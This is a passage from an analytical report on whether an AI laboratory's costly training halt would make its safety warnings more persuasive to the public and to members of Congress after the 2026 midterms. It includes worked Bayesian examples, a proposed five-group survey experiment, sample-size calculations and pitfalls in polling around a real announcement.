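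But a laboratory can weaken this evidence by announcing a halt alongside requests that benefit it. Officials can judge each of Anthropic's requests by whom it would hurt. The proposed wait before a new model can help build the next one would slow Anthropic down. The export bills, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, would mainly hurt Nvidia and the Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. Anthropic might well support those bills even if it saw no danger in its own models.

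### What officials did in autumn 2026

On 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed a slowdown within nine hours of each other. Four competitors are unlikely to agree to a plan that would help only one of them, but all four might want rules that keep newcomers out. Berkowitz suggests another shared motive, because publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms.

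Some members of Congress were pleading with House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, but Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models by the November midterm elections. This doesn't show that the companies persuaded no one, because members had an election to fight, President Trump opposed slowing AI down, and influential critics warned that China would catch up. Little action had backed the September calls, too, although OpenAI had paused some of its training in August.

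Berkowitz mentions other causes of the demand for action: the unpopularity of data centres, public panic about doom scenarios and legislators' discovery that cracking down on AI could win votes.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). News that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had come out only the day before, presumably after negotiations had begun. OpenAI's earlier pauses could have contributed, but so could the incidents that prompted them, the approaching election and a shared wish to avoid binding rules.

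The accord is also poor evidence that Trump had become more worried, because he could have signed a cautious document without changing his mind about the danger. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported after the election that he had recently declared himself "100% in favor" of superintelligence.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few seats missing from the count. On 4 November, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong AI legislation "much more likely". Anthropic announced its delay almost four weeks later, so the announcement can't explain his judgement.

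The election was not mainly about AI either. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises an article by the journalist Casey Newton, says voters punished Republicans over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, and that anger at the administration's support for AI companies also played a part. The Business Times attributes the better prospects for safety legislation to the Democratic victories and growing public concern, not to anything the laboratories had given up.

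The prospects improved largely because voters replaced some officials and gave others more power. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI development the day after the election. She was already in Congress, but her party will now choose which bills come to a vote. A forecaster who counted the supporters of regulation in each Congress could mistake this change in membership for persuasion. Comparing the same members before and after a halt would avoid this.

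### Which officials a halt should move most

Even with their new majorities, Democrats can't pass most laws alone. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump can veto it. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to reach 60 and 12 to reach the 67 needed to override a veto. They would need more if any Democrats disagreed, and the party is divided over licensing, liability and taxation.

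A halt is therefore most useful if it reaches officials who haven't made up their minds. Suppose three senators each think there is a 0.30 chance that AI models could escape human control. They hear that a laboratory has delayed training, perhaps only to protect its trade secrets, and each raises her estimate to 0.36, as the listener did in the earlier example. What they do depends on how worried each must be before she votes for a safety law:

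| Senator | Votes for the law if her estimate is above | Vote before the halt | Vote after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in favour | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Undecided | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| Under pressure from her party | 0.70 | No | No |

All three changed their beliefs by the same amount, but only the undecided senator changed her vote.

Officials who know what the halt cost should respond more. Suppose the undecided senator needed an estimate above 0.50, so that the news alone wasn't enough. Her committee then obtains the laboratory's records and learns that it could have protected its secrets without delaying. She had thought it would delay with probability 0.40 if the danger was real and 0.30 if it wasn't, and she now lowers the second figure to 0.10. Her estimate becomes

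(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.19 ≈ 0.63

and she votes for the law. If the records showed that the model wasn't ready in any case, the halt would lose most of its force with her.

Officials who can ignore the party line need less persuading, and some Republicans have already ignored it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, for example, introduced a bill to make AI developers liable for harm. Voters may give others a reason to follow. MeriTalk cites an NBC News exit poll in which 39% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

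In Brazil, mayors in their last permitted term were about as likely to adopt the reminder letters as mayors who could seek re-election, though the comparison was imprecise. This evidence doesn't support the idea that officials who can't run again are even freer to act.

A halt could also weaken officials' support for a law, as it might weaken the public's. A six-week delay will probably not change how most members of Congress vote. The most likely exceptions are a few Republicans, and Democrats with doubts about a particular bill, if they have taken no public position and their staff have found out what the delay cost.

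## Test the prediction with experiments and polls

If a halt adds 2 to 4 points to the effect of a laboratory's warning, a large experiment can detect it. Comparing ordinary polls from before and after a real halt can't isolate the halt's effect, because other events will have influenced opinion in the meantime.

### What a change between two polls can show

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. Someone could cite this rise as evidence that OpenAI's August pause had alarmed the public.

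But if both polls had the 3-point margin of error that The Straits Times gives for September, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. So the true change could range from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7.

Larger polls would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show what caused the change. The attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation, the industry's calls for a slowdown and the midterm campaign all happened within the same few months, and any of them could have made people more negative about AI.

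Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. That averages about 0.7 points a month, so opinion might have become slightly more negative between August and September even without any dramatic news.

### The closest experiments so far

An experiment avoids these problems if every group answers during the same few days, because the news affects them all alike. Several experiments on messages about AI come close to what a forecaster needs, but none compares a warning from a laboratory that halts with the same warning from one that carries on.

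*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Participants read a message from either a scientist or a journalist saying that AI was good or bad for the environment, and a control group read neither message. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive messages raised belief that AI would help the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative ones lowered it by 29.4.

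The choice of speaker reliably affected only one of many outcomes, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and that effect could easily be due to chance. But neither speaker had anything to lose, so the experiment doesn't test reluctant testimony. With roughly 430 people per group, it could also have missed a small difference between the speakers.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company and having come to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. The experiment varied what the company did, and some versions said whether it had safeguards. Participants then rated their support for the project, which doesn't measure whether they would believe a warning about it.

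A University of Zurich team ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophes AI could cause, its present harms, such as discrimination, or its benefits. They worried much more about present harms than about future catastrophes. The team varied the message rather than the speaker, but showed that researchers can recruit samples this large.

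Anyone planning an experiment on halts should also search public registries of study plans, because a similar experiment may be registered but not yet published.

### How to build the experiment

The experiment needs five groups:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Warning only | A laboratory describes a danger in its newest model and carries on training |
| Costly halt | The same warning, but the laboratory has stopped training for at least six weeks and says what this will cost |
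| Halt with an obvious gain | The same warning, halt and cost, plus the fact that the laboratory was behind schedule and needed the time |
| Independent scientists | The same warning from university scientists who tested the model and own no AI shares |
| Control | An article of similar length on an unrelated subject |

The difference between the costly halt and the warning alone is the effect to be forecast. The researchers should preregister that comparison and then proceed as follows:

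1. Write the text from real news coverage and change only what the comparison requires. For example, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, also reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. If only the halt groups read about that wait, it could explain part of the difference.
2. Ask a few hundred other people what they expect the laboratory to say, as Wood did with Jim.
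3. Assign participants to groups at random and have them read the text. Ask about policy and danger first, then about surprise and sincerity, and leave the laboratory's motives until last.
4. Return four weeks later with the same questions on policy and danger. Before asking them, remind a random half of the participants who gave the warning and what the speaker did. This tests whether any fading comes from no longer thinking about the source.

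Reusing existing survey questions makes the results easier to compare with other surveys. The Reuters/Ipsos question on whether slowing AI would be good or bad provides a baseline of 55%. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures perceived danger on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". That question is very general, so the researchers should also ask about the specific danger in the warning.

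A baseline measured in one audience may not apply to another. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, but about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

To measure sincerity, the researchers can ask whether the speaker believes the warning. To measure motives, they can begin with an open question and then ask whether the company puts safety over profits, as *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) did. That study averaged the answer with the answers to two other questions, including whether an AI's creators can control all its versions. An experiment on halts should keep these answers separate, because a halt could make a company seem more honest but less in control, and the average might not change.

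### How many people each group needs

To compare two percentages, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is support after the warning alone and p₂ is support after the warning and halt. The 1.96 sets the *significance level* at 5%, so the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%.

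For a rise from 55% to 58%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2436) / 0.0009 ≈ 4,300

The number needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller:

| Effect to detect, from 55% | People per group | Total for five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,530 | 7,700 |
| 3 points | 4,300 | 21,400 |
| 2 points | 9,700 | 48,300 |
| 1 point | 38,800 | 194,000 |

Researchers who can't afford to recruit five groups of 4,300 people should run just the warning-only and costly-halt groups, which need about 8,600 people in total. Shrinking all five groups would leave every comparison with too little statistical power.

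Researchers can also save money by asking participants for their opinions a week or so before the experiment. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the number of participants needed by about half, to roughly 2,200 per group. Some people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, but mixing the AI questions with others would make this less likely.

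If a fifth of participants drop out before the follow-up, the researchers have to start with about 5,400 per group to have 4,300 left. If only a sixth of a 3-point effect remains by then, detecting that half a point would take about 155,000 people per group. A follow-up with 4,300 per group can show whether most of the effect has gone, but not whether a small part of it remains.

### How to study a real halt

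The experiment shows how people respond to a text that a researcher gives them. To study a real announcement, researchers can interview a new random sample every day for several weeks and compare the answers from before and after it. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández explain in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* that this comparison assumes that nothing else affecting the answers changed at the same time, and that the people interviewed afterwards resemble those interviewed before.

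Anthropic's November delay would have been a poor test case because Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay within hours. Even interviews from the day before and the day after couldn't separate the effect of Amodei's announcement from the effect of the essay. If the essay was a response to Amodei, the researchers could at least measure the joint effect of his announcement and the reaction to it, but if it had been planned anyway, it would be a competing explanation for any change in opinion.

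The delay was also partly expected, because the prospectus had disclosed it a month earlier. Muñoz and colleagues warn that people who anticipate an event may change their attitudes before it happens. They also warn about events whose timing someone has chosen, since a company could wait until opinion was already moving its way.

Differences between early and late respondents can produce a false effect too. In the European Social Survey, older people, less educated people and those without paid work tended to be interviewed earlier. If a halt came midway through such a survey, opinion might seem to change only because more of the later respondents had jobs. Drawing a new sample each day reduces this problem, but researchers should still check that the people interviewed before and after the halt match on age, education and work. They shouldn't adjust for trust in the laboratory, because the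 halt may have changed it.

Comparing more days of polling lets researchers detect smaller changes in opinion, but it also leaves more time for other AI news to affect the results. With 300 interviews a day, two weeks on each side gives 4,200 people before and 4,200 after, enough to detect a change of about 3 points. Three days on each side gives only 900 people in each group, so the researchers could reliably detect only a change of about 6.5 points or more.

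Researchers can check for drift by picking an arbitrary date before the halt and comparing the pre-halt interviews on either side of it. If opinion seems to jump there as well, the apparent effect of the halt may just be part of a trend.

Many of the people interviewed afterwards won't have heard of the halt. Dividing the overall change in opinion by the share who had heard gives the average effect on those who had, if the halt affected nobody else. Comparing them directly with people who hadn't heard would be misleading, because people who follow AI news probably held different opinions to begin with.

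Polling on a comparison topic helps to account for changes in the general mood. Suppose support for slowing AI rises by 3 points after a halt, while support for stricter rules on social media rises by 2. A general turn against technology companies, perhaps because of an election campaign, could explain 2 of the 3 points. The comparison topic shouldn't be too close to AI, as data centres would be, because a halt might change opinions about that topic too. The comparison also can't account for the effect of other news about AI.

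Polling officials requires a separate panel, because a national sample contains hardly any of them. Interviewing the same officials before and after a halt takes far fewer people than drawing two separate samples. If 6% of them switched to supporting a safety law and 2% switched away, about 390 officials interviewed twice would be enough to detect the net change of 4 points. Two separate samples would need about 2,400 officials each.

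A panel can't show whether the halt caused the change, so the researchers should add an experiment in which a random half of the officials receive a briefing on what the halt cost. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar experiment that randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. The readings differed in both author and argument, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the author. A test on officials should keep the argument the same.

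### Errors that exaggerate the effect

The easiest mistake is to measure only trust. A laboratory that pays for the study has a reason to prefer that measure, because it benefits from being trusted even if nobody becomes more worried about AI.

Researchers can also describe a cost that real audiences would never notice. Telling participants that a six-week delay cost $1.6 billion would test a story that few people have read. Gangwar's opening summary gives the length of the delay and the reasons for it, but no sum of money. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* includes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a long time in such a close race. But it misreports his proposal that new models wait 60 to 90 days before helping to produce their replacements, saying instead that he wants them to have that long to help.

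People learn of a halt from reports like these, so the researchers should include a version with only a headline. They should also keep participants who misread it. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. That made sense for a study of wording, but in a study of halts it would leave out many of the people whose reactions the forecaster wants to predict.

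Testing the warning without its critics' response is just as unrealistic. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* could provide that response. It describes how cigarette executives met in 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of directly fighting the evidence against smoking, and it presents talk of existential risk as the AI industry's own, very different strategy. Engagious tested an opposing script in its focus groups, but the arguments it describes were promises about health, food and the economy, which participants largely disbelieved. An attack on the speaker's motives might weaken the warning more than those promises did.

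To find out whether such a reply eliminates a 3-point effect, researchers would need to test the warning alone and the warning with the halt, each with and without the reply, using about 8,600 people in each of the four groups. A cheaper option is to show the reply to everyone who reads the laboratory's warning. This would measure what the halt adds when people have heard from both sides, but not how much the reply reduces the warning's persuasiveness.
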